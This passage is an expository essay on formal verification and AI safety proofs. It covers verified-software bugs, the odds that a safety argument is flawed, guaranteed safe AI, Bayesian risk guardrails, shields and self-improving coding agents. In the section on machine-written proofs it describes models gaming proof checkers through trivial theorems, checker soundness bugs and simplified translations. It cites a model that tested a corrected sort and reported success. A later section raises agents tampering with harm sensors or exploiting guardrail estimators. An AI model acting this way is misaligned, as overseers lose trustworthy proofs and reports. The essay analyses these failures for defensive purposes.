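- The proof checker has a bug and accepted a proof whose conclusion doesn't follow.
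- The specification is wrong. It limits the average pressure over each minute, and a spike lasting two seconds burst the tank.
- An assumption about the environment is false. Someone connected a second pump last week, and the axioms mention only one.
- The device doesn't match its description. The valve has rusted and opens only halfway.

Even a perfect proof checker has no access to the tank, so it can't detect a rusty valve or a formula that ignores short spikes. Once the axioms describe pipes and valves as well as numbers, whether the formal system is sound depends on the state of the pipes and valves.

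### Can anyone prove that a program works?

Computer scientists have argued about this gap for decades, mostly when discussing *program verification*, the practice of proving that a program meets its specification. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces the practice back to Alan Turing (in 1948) and John von Neumann, who each showed how to prove a small program correct.

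Thirty years later, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that verification was bound to fail for programs of any practical size. Their main argument compares program verifications with mathematical proofs. Mathematicians don't believe a theorem just because someone has published a proof, since published proofs are often wrong. In 1879 Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Heawood found a fatal flaw in it eleven years later. Mathematicians discover such errors by reading one another's proofs, restating them and using them in new work. The paper argued that nobody does this with the verification of a program, which can be thousands of lines long and has no interesting ideas in it, so people can believe it only on blind faith.

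De Millo and colleagues also argued that people's requirements start out informal and a program is formal, so at some point somebody has to take an informal step, which no proof can cover. They said that a match between a program and its specification is good evidence only if the two have independent origins, but in practice programmers revise each in light of the other whenever something fails. They also warned that people who believe a system can't fail tend to remove its backups, so when it does fail, it fails badly. The designers of the programming language Euclid, for example, made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected programmers to verify every Euclid program.

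De Millo and colleagues predicted that no verifier would ever accept a real-life program, but researchers have since verified a C compiler and the kernel of an operating system. The argument about readers is also much weaker now, because a short checking program can go through a proof that no person would finish. People then have to read only the specification, which is usually much shorter than the program. But the objection about the informal step from what people want to what the specification states still holds, because a checker can't check that step.

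Other computer scientists thought the essay had argued against a weak version of the case for verification. A note on *Letter to the Editor*, a 1979 reply in the same journal, says the essay made some excellent observations. But it objects that the essay offered a choice between engineering without any verification and an unrealistic view held only by verification's most naive supporters, of whom there were "quite a few".

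Fetzer (1988), a philosopher, made a more radical objection in *Program Verification*. He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which have effects when a machine runs them. Deduction can establish facts about algorithms, but a running program is part of a physical system, and we can learn how physical systems behave only from experience. Fetzer concluded that a method that completely guarantees a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

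Ten researchers, including several leading figures in verification, replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, saying that nobody in the field claimed to give an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that the computer scientist Tony Hoare had claimed nearly that. Hoare had written that programming is an exact science, because we can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of running it. Fetzer also denied having called verification useless. He objected to people pursuing it in the false belief that it can guarantee how a program will perform.

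The logician Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, also quoted Hoare's sentence with some words missing. A reader pointed out that Hoare had written of the consequences of running a program "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the missing words don't settle the matter, because "environment" can mean a computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Hoare is right if it means the description, and Fetzer is right if it means the surroundings.

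Barwise thought both sides were prone to what he called the Fallacy of Identification, mistaking a mathematical model for the thing it models. A theorem about a model of a computer is true of the computer to the extent that the model fits it. The same holds for all applied mathematics, including the calculations about bridges and orbits that engineers rely on. Three of Fetzer's other critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, argued that a physical logic gate is so close to the mathematical function it implements that the difference hardly matters.

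Fetzer's claim also has a short counterexample if it means that nobody can ever verify a program that runs on a real machine. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, points out that verification compares a program with a specification. If the specification is a logical truth, such as "the valve opens or it doesn't", a one-step proof shows that the program meets it, whatever the hardware does. The counterexample is correct, but an engineer learns nothing from its guarantee. An informative guarantee about the valve has to rely on premises about the valve.

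Barwise thought the bigger problem was that proving that a program carries out a given algorithm is of little use if the algorithm is wrong for the job. To show that a whole computer system does its job, somebody also has to model its surroundings and its users, including what the users believe about the system and what they are likely to want from it. Barwise considered this far harder than modelling the computer. He expected it to cause the most trouble in applications such as air traffic control, where the situations that matter most are those the designers failed to foresee.

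### Bugs in verified software

How much the gap matters in practice depends on how often verified software fails and where the faults are. Two groups of researchers have looked for such faults systematically.

A proof about a program's code may not hold for the program that actually runs if the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for a machine, makes mistakes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers for such mistakes in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They built a tool called Csmith, which writes random programs in the language C. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. When the outputs differed, at least one compiler had to be wrong, and a majority vote usually indicated which. The C standard leaves the meaning of some code open, so two correct compilers can disagree about it. Csmith therefore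 had to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour.

In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. GCC and LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers, had 281 of the bugs, and 124 of those were in the middle part of the compiler, which rearranges code to make it run faster.

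They also tested CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved that its central stages preserve the meaning of a program. They found six bugs that made it produce wrong code without any warning. In one, CompCert got the wrong answer when it checked which was larger, −1 or a number that could only be 0 or 1. All six were in the front end, the part that first reads the program, which the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of a processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. CompCert's developers had assumed that the next tool would catch numbers over the limit, and it did.

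In the verified middle part, Yang and colleagues found none of the errors they had found in every other compiler. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, partly because of their reports. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Yang and colleagues could no longer find any wrong-code errors in the version under development. Csmith leaves out some features of C, such as floating-point numbers and recursion, so this is strong evidence only about the features it generates.

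The second group studied distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and have to agree on it even if some of them crash. The protocols for this are hard to program correctly. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications, feeding the systems faulty network traffic and file operations, and checking whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

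| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the operating system interrupted the verifier with a signal, it could accept an incorrect program |
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi's server crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

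The *shim layer* is the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system and the network. Each proof relied on assumptions about what this code does, and all 11 bugs in it arose because the code didn't match those assumptions. Chapar's proof, for instance, assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A server that received an old update twice could apply it again and overwrite a newer one. A user could then see the reply to a message without seeing the message. In Verdi, a client could hide a second command inside a request, and the server would then answer ordinary requests incorrectly.

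Fonseca and colleagues searched three verified systems, including their protocols, for more than eight months and found no protocol bugs. Their review of known bugs in mature unverified systems turned up many protocol bugs. The 16 bugs they found in the verified systems were in interface code, which typically amounts to only a few hundred lines. The sample was small, all three systems were research prototypes, and nobody knows how many bugs the search missed. The study excluded bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier.

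In both studies, the verified parts did what the proofs guaranteed, and the faults were concentrated at the boundaries, where a proof relies on assumptions about how the next component behaves. An engineer who has a verified controller for the tank should therefore test the code that reads the pressure sensor and the code that moves the valve, and worry less about the logic between them. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools on this principle, which detect 13 of the 16 bugs without testing the verified code.

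### When a machine writes the proof

The developers of CompCert and Verdi wanted to know whether their software worked. Language models can now write both programs and proofs, and a model trained to get proofs accepted may do so in ways its users didn't intend. Like the hostile program in Slepnev's example, it might supply a valid proof that is useless to the person who receives it.

An action can be unsafe despite a valid safety proof, most easily because the proof is of the wrong statement. Suppose a model proves "whenever the controller's program finishes its calculation, the pressure is below the limit". A program that never finishes satisfies this statement, however high the pressure gets. A small mistake in a definition can also make a theorem trivial, and the proof checker will still accept it because the theorem is true.

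A model may also prove something about a different program from the one it was given. To use a proof assistant, which is software that checks formal proofs, people often have to translate a program into the assistant's language. If the program is complicated, a model may simplify it during the translation and verify the simpler version, which may miss bugs in the parts it simplified. Something similar has happened in testing. When programmers gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately flawed sorting routine and asked for a test of it, the model wrote a correct version, tested that and reported success.

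The checker can also be a weak point. In ACL2, a proof assistant long used in industry, a user can mark code as trusted, and the system then accepts what the code does without a proof. This helps connect verified code to ordinary software, but it also lets a user "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3. Lean, a proof assistant popular with mathematicians, can run arbitrary code while it processes a file. In early 2026, the public bug list for another assistant, Agda, had 9 open and 74 closed reports of ways to prove a contradiction. Any one of these could let a model prove any statement.

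An honest author is unlikely to build a proof on such a bug by accident, but a system rewarded for every accepted proof has a reason to look for one. There is little evidence so far that models do this with proof assistants, and one Lean user who inspects machine-written proofs for such tricks reported finding none. Lean does its essential checking in a small core with no widely known holes, and its developers now offer a separate tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

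Better checking tools can deal with false theorems, but not with true theorems that don't establish what was intended. People who work with machine-written proofs try to catch the second kind by writing the main statement themselves, and by running the original program and its formal version on the same inputs to see whether they agree. Both methods put a person or a test at the informal step that De Millo and colleagues described. They also help with another worry, which is that when one model writes the program, the specification and the proof, there is no independent standard for checking any of them.

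### The chance that the argument is wrong

Since any of these links can fail, a proof that a disaster won't happen leaves some chance that it will. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) give a formula for that chance in *Probing the Improbable*. They developed it for scientific reports on catastrophes such as asteroid impacts, and used the safety reports on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as a test case.

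Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument about it is sound, which here means free of serious errors of any kind. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives P(X | A), the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. The probability that matters for a decision is P(X), and

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of the disaster if it is. Then

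P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million, which is a hundred times the stated risk. Almost all of it comes from the second term. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both figures in their own example and get just over one in a million.

A proof that the disaster is impossible corresponds to P(X | A) = 0. The first term disappears, but with the same figures for a flawed argument, the total is still about one in ten million. So proving that the tank can't burst is hardly better here than showing that it has a one in a billion chance of bursting. To reduce the risk further, the engineer has to make a flaw in the argument less likely or less dangerous.

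For ordinary risks the correction is negligible. If an argument leads to an estimated risk of 10%, the corrected figure might be 10.001%, and nobody would act differently. The correction matters when the stated risk is tiny and the stakes are large, which is when people are most likely to ask for a proof.

Doubt about an argument that a risk is close to zero raises the estimate of that risk, because nearly every other possible value is higher. By the same reasoning, doubt about an argument that a disaster is nearly certain lowers the estimate. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, for arguments in general, doubt shows only that the risk is uncertain, not that it is higher.

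Nobody knows P(not A) exactly, but there is evidence that it is seldom as small as one in a billion. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers never get retracted, so the rate of serious errors is probably higher. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, make mistakes in about 1% to 2% of drug doses. A search routine in Java's standard library had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists.

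To make the estimate easier, they divide an argument into three parts: the background theory (T), the model derived from it (M) and the calculations (C). A theory or a model doesn't have to be exactly right, only accurate enough for the purpose. If errors in calculation are independent of the rest, then

P(A) = P(T) P(M | T) P(C),

where each letter now stands for the statement that the part in question is adequate.

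The division shows how much a formal proof can contribute. Suppose the physics behind the tank's safety case is 99.99% certain, the model of the tank has a 99% chance of being adequate, and an engineer's hand calculations have a 99% chance of being correct. The chance of a flaw somewhere is then about 2%. If the engineer replaces the calculations with a machine-checked proof that has only a one in a million chance of error, the chance of a flaw falls to about 1%. That remaining risk comes almost entirely from the model, which the proof doesn't check.

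Adding a second argument can help more than improving the first. Suppose a second, independent argument also gives a risk of one in a billion and has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk in that case is again 1 in 10,000, the total risk is about 1.1 in a billion, close to the one in a billion given by each argument.

This depends on the two arguments failing independently. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for one of their test programs. But they also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which several programs written for the same task had many errors that coincided. Two proofs about the tank that share a specification and a description of the valve will both fail if the description is wrong. An argument based on the strength of a burst disc is much closer to independent,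 because the disc works even if the controller and its valve don't.

An argument can allow for errors in some of its parts, for instance by giving two proofs of the same step. Ord and colleagues note that an argument can't fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed, since that would take a further argument about it. To judge how far to trust its proofs, an agent therefore needs some evidence from outside them, such as tests of the device or the track record of similar proofs.

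### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach they called guaranteed safe AI, which would apply proofs of this kind to AI systems that act in the physical world. It combines a safety specification with a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and other people can check this certificate. The suggester-verifier agent of Fallenstein and Soares has a similar structure, except that its function EU serves as both world model and specification.

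Andrew Dickson objected in the same year that the approach can't give strong guarantees about serious threats in the near future. He argued that physics, chemistry and biology don't come with a complete set of symbolic rules from which a program could derive what will happen, and that even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. This is a more practical form of Fetzer's objection that deduction alone can never establish how a physical system will behave. For the systems people worry about most, Dickson holds, nobody can obtain the premises such a deduction would need.

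Defenders of the proposal, including its co-author Nora Ammann, have an answer to the part of the objection that comes from Fetzer. The certificate is explicitly relative to the world model, so it isn't meant to establish facts about the world by deduction alone. In the notation of Ord and colleagues, it gives a value for P(X | A). The model is also written down, so critics can look for mistakes in it more easily than in assumptions that exist only in a designer's head.

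Dickson's practical point is harder to answer, but a world model doesn't have to be complete or precise to be useful. An engineer who isn't sure how fast a valve opens can write that it takes between one and ten seconds. A proof that covers the whole range then holds for every valve within it, including one slowed by a little rust. But a wider range is a weaker assumption, so less can be proved from it. If the tank is safe only when the valve opens within four seconds, no proof will cover the full range, and someone has to measure the valve.

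Adding detail to the model causes problems too. A proof about a reactor's control software could take the behaviour of the compiler, the chip and the reactor's temperature as given, or it could include a description of each. Every description makes the statement to be proved longer, until checking that the statement is right becomes as hard as checking the software was. The descriptions may also be wrong without anyone suspecting it. Programmers normally assume that a computer's memory keeps its contents until a program changes them. A proof that relies on this assumption doesn't protect against RowHammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly reads the same rows of memory to flip bits in neighbouring rows that it has no permission to change.

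The approach therefore looks most promising where an AI system affects the world through a few well-understood devices. For a system that controls one valve, engineers can describe the physics, allow for wear and test the description against the real tank. An AI system that advises millions of people affects the world through what they do with the advice, so a world model for it would have to predict their behavior. Barwise thought it a nightmare to model even a single user of a computer program.

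Even for ordinary software, where the "world" is little more than a programming language and a computer, finding the proof is not always the hardest part. In early 2026, people who worked on machine-written proofs still counted two other tasks among the main bottlenecks. One was working out what users want a specification to require and checking that the specification requires it. The other was making proof checkers hard to fool. Guaranteed safe AI needs solutions to both, as well as a way to check whether its world model is accurate enough before anyone relies on the certificate.

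## How much weight a safety proof should carry

A proof that an action is safe still leaves some chance of disaster, and an agent often has attractive options that nobody has proved safe. Its designer therefore has to decide how much weight to give a proof. The agent could act whenever it has a safety proof, or only when it has one. It could also treat a proof as strong evidence that the risk is low, and take whichever action has the highest expected utility.

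The rule of acting on any safety proof works best when delay is harmful and the proof covers nearly everything that matters. If a fire breaks out beside the tank and the controller can prove that opening the valve keeps the pressure below the limit, it should open the valve without looking for a better action. The rule works badly when a much better action is available, or when the stakes are so high that even a small chance of a flawed proof is unacceptable.

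Requiring a proof makes the most sense when the agent has a safe fallback and can't trust the source of its proposals. Suppose the controller's risk estimates are badly wrong for one action in a thousand. A program that proposes actions at random will rarely pick one of these, but a program that searches for the highest estimated utility will tend to find them, because underestimating an action's risk makes it look better than it is. A proof check leaves such a program much less to exploit, but it also makes the agent give up every good action that it can't prove safe.

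An agent that maximises expected utility can take a good action that has no proof and turn down one that does. This approach suits routine decisions, where past failures give reliable probabilities. It does badly when the probabilities are guesses, and very small ones are especially hard to guess. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, cites psychological evidence that people give small probabilities too much weight and make mistakes when they combine probabilities.

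### A break-even example

Suppose the controller has proved one action safe, and the action is worth 1 if all goes well. There is a 0.0001 chance that a flaw in the proof leads to disaster. Another action is worth 10, but the controller has no proof about it, and the chance of disaster is 0.01. A disaster costs L and wipes out the benefit. The expected utilities are

EU(proved) = 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001L

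EU(unproved) = 0.99 × 10 − 0.01L.

They are equal when 0.0099L = 8.9001, which gives L = 899. Above that, the proved action is better. If the controller can also do nothing, safely and for a value of 0, the proved action beats doing nothing only while L is below 9,999. The three rules then lead to these choices:

| Cost of a disaster | Act on any proof | Act only on a proof, and only if it beats doing nothing | Maximise expected utility |
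|---|---|---|---|
| Below 899 | Proved action | Proved action | Unproved action |
| Between 899 and 9,999 | Proved action | Proved action | Proved action |
| Above 9,999 | Proved action | Nothing | Nothing |

The proof's reliability hardly affects the choice between the two actions. If the proof were infallible, the break-even loss would fall from 899 to 890, and if it were ten times as likely to be wrong, the break-even loss would rise to 989. The estimated risk of the unproved action matters far more. If that risk were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the unproved action would be the better choice up to a loss of 9,989. So an engineer who is unsure which action to take should usually study the unproved one.

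The proof's reliability matters when the agent is choosing between the proved action and doing nothing. If the chance of disaster is 0.001, the action is worth taking only if L is below 999. If the chance is 0.00001, the limit on L rises to 99,999.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Now suppose the pressure is rising, and leaving the valve shut has a 0.05 chance of disaster. The controller has no time to finish any proof, so it can only do nothing or take the unproved action. Doing nothing has an expected utility of −0.05L and the unproved action has one of 9.9 − 0.01L, so the unproved action is better however bad a disaster would be. If L is 10,000, doing nothing has an expected utility of −500 and the unproved action has one of −90.1.

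Higher stakes strengthen the case for requiring a proof when the fallback is safe, but they weaken it here because the gap between the two options, 9.9 + 0.04L, grows with L. A designer who also required a proof that doing nothing is safe would leave the controller with no permitted option.

A fallback licence works better in this situation than a rule that requires proof of absolute safety, because it may be easy to prove that an action is no worse than a bad fallback. But the proof needs a premise about how dangerous the fallback is, and somebody has to supply that premise in time.

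### Small risks add up

A risk that is acceptable once may be unacceptable a thousand times. If each of n independent acts has a chance p of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 1,000 actions carries an independent 0.001 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. In the break-even example, taking the proved action 1,000 times carries a 9.5% chance of at least one disaster, while taking the unproved action as often makes one almost certain. To keep the total risk below 1% over 1,000 actions, a designer has to limit the risk of each to about 0.00001.

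The formula assumes that the acts fail independently, which isn't true if they all rely on the same proof. Suppose there is a 0.0001 chance that the proof has a flaw that causes a disaster whenever the controller uses it. The chance of at least one disaster is still 0.0001 after a thousand uses, because either the first use fails or none does. If the controller uses a new proof for each act, each proof adds another chance of error.

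An agent that maximises expected utility also has to count what a disaster would prevent it from doing later. Suppose a burst tank causes damage of 500. If that were the only loss, the controller should take the unproved action. But if the burst would also put the controller out of service and forfeit an expected 1,000 in later utility, the total loss is 1,500 and the proved action is better. On the controller's last day, there is no later utility to lose, so the loss is 500 and the unproved action is better again.

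### Absolute constraints

Some people would refuse to treat a disaster as only finitely bad. They hold that an agent must never do certain things, whatever the benefit. Jackson and Smith (2006) argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* that such views face problems when the agent is unsure whether an action is of a forbidden kind.

The view could forbid every action that has any chance of being of that kind. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that almost any action might break a forgotten promise, so an absolute ban on breaking promises would make almost every action wrong. Similarly, a rule never to risk bursting the tank would forbid even the actions that the controller has proved safe. If the prohibition instead applies only when the agent is certain, it almost never applies. The remaining option is to forbid an action when its chance of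 being of that kind is above some threshold t.

Jackson and Smith object to thresholds with a case about two skiers. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. Your moral theory requires you to shoot deliberate killers in defence of others, but absolutely forbids shooting someone who endangers people innocently. Suppose the threshold t is a 5% chance of innocence, and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. You may then shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 7.8%, so it seems you may not shoot both.

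Huemer finds the same problem in criminal justice. A system that lets courts convict on less than certainty is virtually certain to punish some innocent people, but one that requires certainty can never convict anyone.

An absolutist might forbid only intentional harm to the innocent, on the grounds that people can be certain of their own intentions. Jackson and Smith doubt that people can be certain of them. Huemer adds that the original question still arises when someone intentionally harms a person who may or may not be innocent.

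Aboodi, Borer and Enoch give another reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*. They argue that moral constraints and rights belong to each person individually, so the combined chance that one of the two skiers is innocent doesn't matter. Each skier has a claim not to be shot on weak evidence, and the evidence against each is strong enough to satisfy that claim. This is a good answer when the risks fall on different people, but it is less helpful in the case of the tank's neighbours, because the same people bear all 1,000 of the controller's risks.

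In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to show where a threshold could come from. He uses *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another when it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket stochastically dominates the heads ticket, although it pays less if the coin lands heads.

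In Tarsney's example, you have a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise counts as better than any ordinary benefit, and breaking one as worse than any ordinary loss. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Painting stochastically dominates the game if the chance that you promised is at least 50%. At exactly 50%, the two options are equally likely to be worth at least 20, but painting is more likely to be worth at least 5, and only painting can keep a promise. At 49%, neither option dominates, because the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only a 49% chance.

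This is far too lax for a tank that might burst, and Tarsney admits it looks too lax for a judge who might punish an innocent person. He offers it as a minimum that stricter principles could add to.

To deal with the skiers, Tarsney proposes applying the threshold to each choice separately, so that you may shoot both because you may shoot each. This has an odd consequence, which he accepts as a drawback. If your only options were to shoot both skiers with a single bullet or to spare both, you would face one choice with a 7.8% risk and would have to let all twenty people die.

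Lee-Stronach thinks critics have given up on absolutism too quickly. He argues that a theory's commitments don't settle how decision theory should represent it, and that most absolutists could adopt some version of expected value theory. Some versions allow for considerations that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh. Tarsney objects to assigning finite values to violations because he thinks this gives up most of what made a morality of constraints distinctive.

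Judging each choice separately would let the controller take 1,000 risks of 0.001 each, even though its designer knows that they will probably end in disaster. But the designer makes a single choice, the rule that the controller will follow throughout its working life. So even on Tarsney's view, the threshold should apply to the total risk from that rule. The designer can limit the controller's total risk over that period, so that each risk it takes reduces how much it may risk later.

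### Bounds instead of proofs

To enforce a limit on risk, an agent has to know how risky each action is. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper bound on this risk that holds even when the agent doesn't know which theory of the world is true. The agent starts with a list of theories, gives each a prior probability and updates them as data come in. Each theory gives a probability that an action will cause harm.

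Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee, one of whose members is right. The committee's average estimate of the risk may be too low if that member is in the minority. Taking the highest estimate avoids this, but lets one eccentric member veto everything. They therefore consider only cautious theories that are also plausible.

Their simplest result assumes that the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution. For a given action, the agent multiplies each theory's current probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then picks the theory with the largest product. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable. Any other theory with a larger product must then predict a higher probability of harm, so the chosen theory's prediction is at least the true risk. The result doesn't give the amount of data needed, so the agent can't tell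 when it can rely on this bound.

The second result drops the assumption about the data. The agent ranks the theories from most to least probable, and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The agent's bound on an action's risk is the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at all times and for all actions. This is because, with at least that probability, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its prior, so the agent never discards it.

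The bound is used as a *guardrail*, a check that rejects an action if its estimated risk is above a limit C. Suppose the controller's proposed action is to open the valve, C is 0.05, and there are three theories.

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The valve works | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| The valve sticks | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| The pipe behind it has a crack | 0.02 | 0.6 |

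The average predicted risk is 0.0145, so a guardrail based on the average allows the action. If α is 0.05, the crack theory is excluded because its probability is lower than that. The highest remaining prediction is 0.02, and the guardrail again allows the action. If α is 0.01, the crack theory stays, and the guardrail rejects the action because that theory predicts a risk of 0.6. The simpler result also leads to a rejection, since the crack theory has the largest product.

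Lowering α strengthens the guarantee but makes the agent more cautious. With α at 0.05, the result guarantees that the bound holds with 90% probability only if the true theory had a prior probability above 0.5. Someone already that confident in the right theory would need the bound much less. Both results also require that the true theory is on the list and that the agent calculates its probabilities exactly.

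Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails in a simple game. In each of up to 25 rounds, an agent picks one of ten actions, each with an unknown average reward. A reward above a certain level makes the game explode and end, so seeking high rewards conflicts with staying safe. They ran 10,000 games for each setting. When the guardrail's setting α was close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so the game seldom exploded but the agent earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the game often exploded. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk.

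One experiment included a guardrail that was given the true risk of every action. With the limit on risk per action set at 0.1, its agents still died often, because small risks add up. If every action carried a risk of 0.1, an agent would have a 93% chance of dying within 25 rounds. So a limit on the risk of each action doesn't keep an agent safe, even when those risks are known exactly.

The tests also showed that a guardrail can be cautious about most actions and still miss the dangerous ones. With a large α, the bound was at least as high as the true risk more often than the theory guaranteed, but it was usually too low for actions with a true risk of 0.5.

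Bengio and colleagues list several problems to solve before anyone could use such a guardrail. Calculating the probabilities exactly is infeasible for realistic sets of theories, so a neural network would have to estimate them, and the agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit the network's errors. The agent might also tamper with the record of harm. The theory that the record shows actual harm and the theory that it shows whatever the sensor reports as harm make the same predictions until someone interferes with the sensor. After that, the data fit the second theory better. A cautious agent that counts tampering as harm could try to avoid the first instance of tampering.

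### Shields

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, has a similar device called a *shield*. It sits between the learner and its surroundings and blocks unsafe actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) for the idea. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a rule that assigns a set of allowed actions to each state. If the learner chooses an action in the set, that action goes ahead. Otherwise the learner has to take an allowed action, such as the one it rates highest.

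This resembles the suggester-verifier design, since nobody has to trust the learner. But the shield only excludes actions, and the learner chooses among the rest by expected reward.

Because a shield removes options, it can't raise the best possible reward and may lower it, but it can still help during training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields in small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to reach a goal without slipping into lava, and the shield blocks actions that make the chance of ending up in the lava too high. Shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents. An agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but had accidents throughout training, so its reward was a poor guide to its safety. In another world, an adversary tries to catch the agent. The shield is designed for a worst-case adversary, and the agent doesn't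 have to learn by trial and error how to avoid it.

These shields rely on a formal model of the world, which the user doesn't have to write or inspect. That works well for a grid world, whose rules are already software, but nobody starts with such a model of a real tank. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* deals with this by learning the model and updating the shield as new data arrive, and finds that this brings trade-offs between safety and exploration. An agent that takes only the actions its shield allows may never collect the data that would show that other actions are safe.

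*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) also updates its shield from data, but it uses some data to enlarge the set of safe states and separate data to certify it, because a set can look safe by luck in the data used to find it. The paper measures performance by the rewards from the actions the agent takes after the shield has filtered its proposals, so a learner gets no credit for proposing unsafe actions that would have earned high rewards.

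A shield can also take past events into account. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a monitor that changes state as events occur, and the actions the agent may take depend on that state. A similar monitor could record how much risk the tank's controller has already taken and tighten the limits as the total grows.

### Programs that test their changes

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) drop the original Gödel machine's requirement for a proof because, in practice, most changes to an AI system can't be proved beneficial. For example, giving a coding agent a new testing tool sounds helpful, but a tool that suits one set-up may confuse an agent in another. Their system instead tries each change and measures the result.

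The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit code. The language model stays fixed, but the agent can edit the code around it. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The agent reads its test logs, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well. It discards the new agent only if the agent doesn't run or can no longer edit code.

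After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of the gains carried over to other tests. The best agent from the SWE-bench run, which was developed without Polyglot, scored 28.9% on it. With a newer language model, that agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the first agent.

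Two of the changes that led to the best agent lowered the score. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both and ended that line of development. The Gödel machine could in principle accept such a change, but only if it proved that the change would improve results later.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wang and colleagues, scores an agent by pooling its test results with those of all its descendants. Suppose one agent passes 3 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 30 of 50, while another passes 5 of 10 and its descendants pass 10 of 50. The first has a pooled score of 55% and the second 25%, so the system is more likely to build on the first. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, this kind of estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with the best results among an agent's descendants, compared with 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure.

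Starting from the same agent, which solved 40% of those tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%. That is a difference of only two tasks, so it is weak evidence that the new method finds better agents. The difference in computing time is clearer, since the new method used 517 processor hours and the older one used 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people had checked, the new method raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%.

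The benchmark itself is unreliable. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some SWE-bench Verified problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Memorised answers can't easily explain the whole gain, because the first and last agents in a run used the same language model. But an agent could improve its score by getting better at recalling answers or guessing what a faulty test requires.

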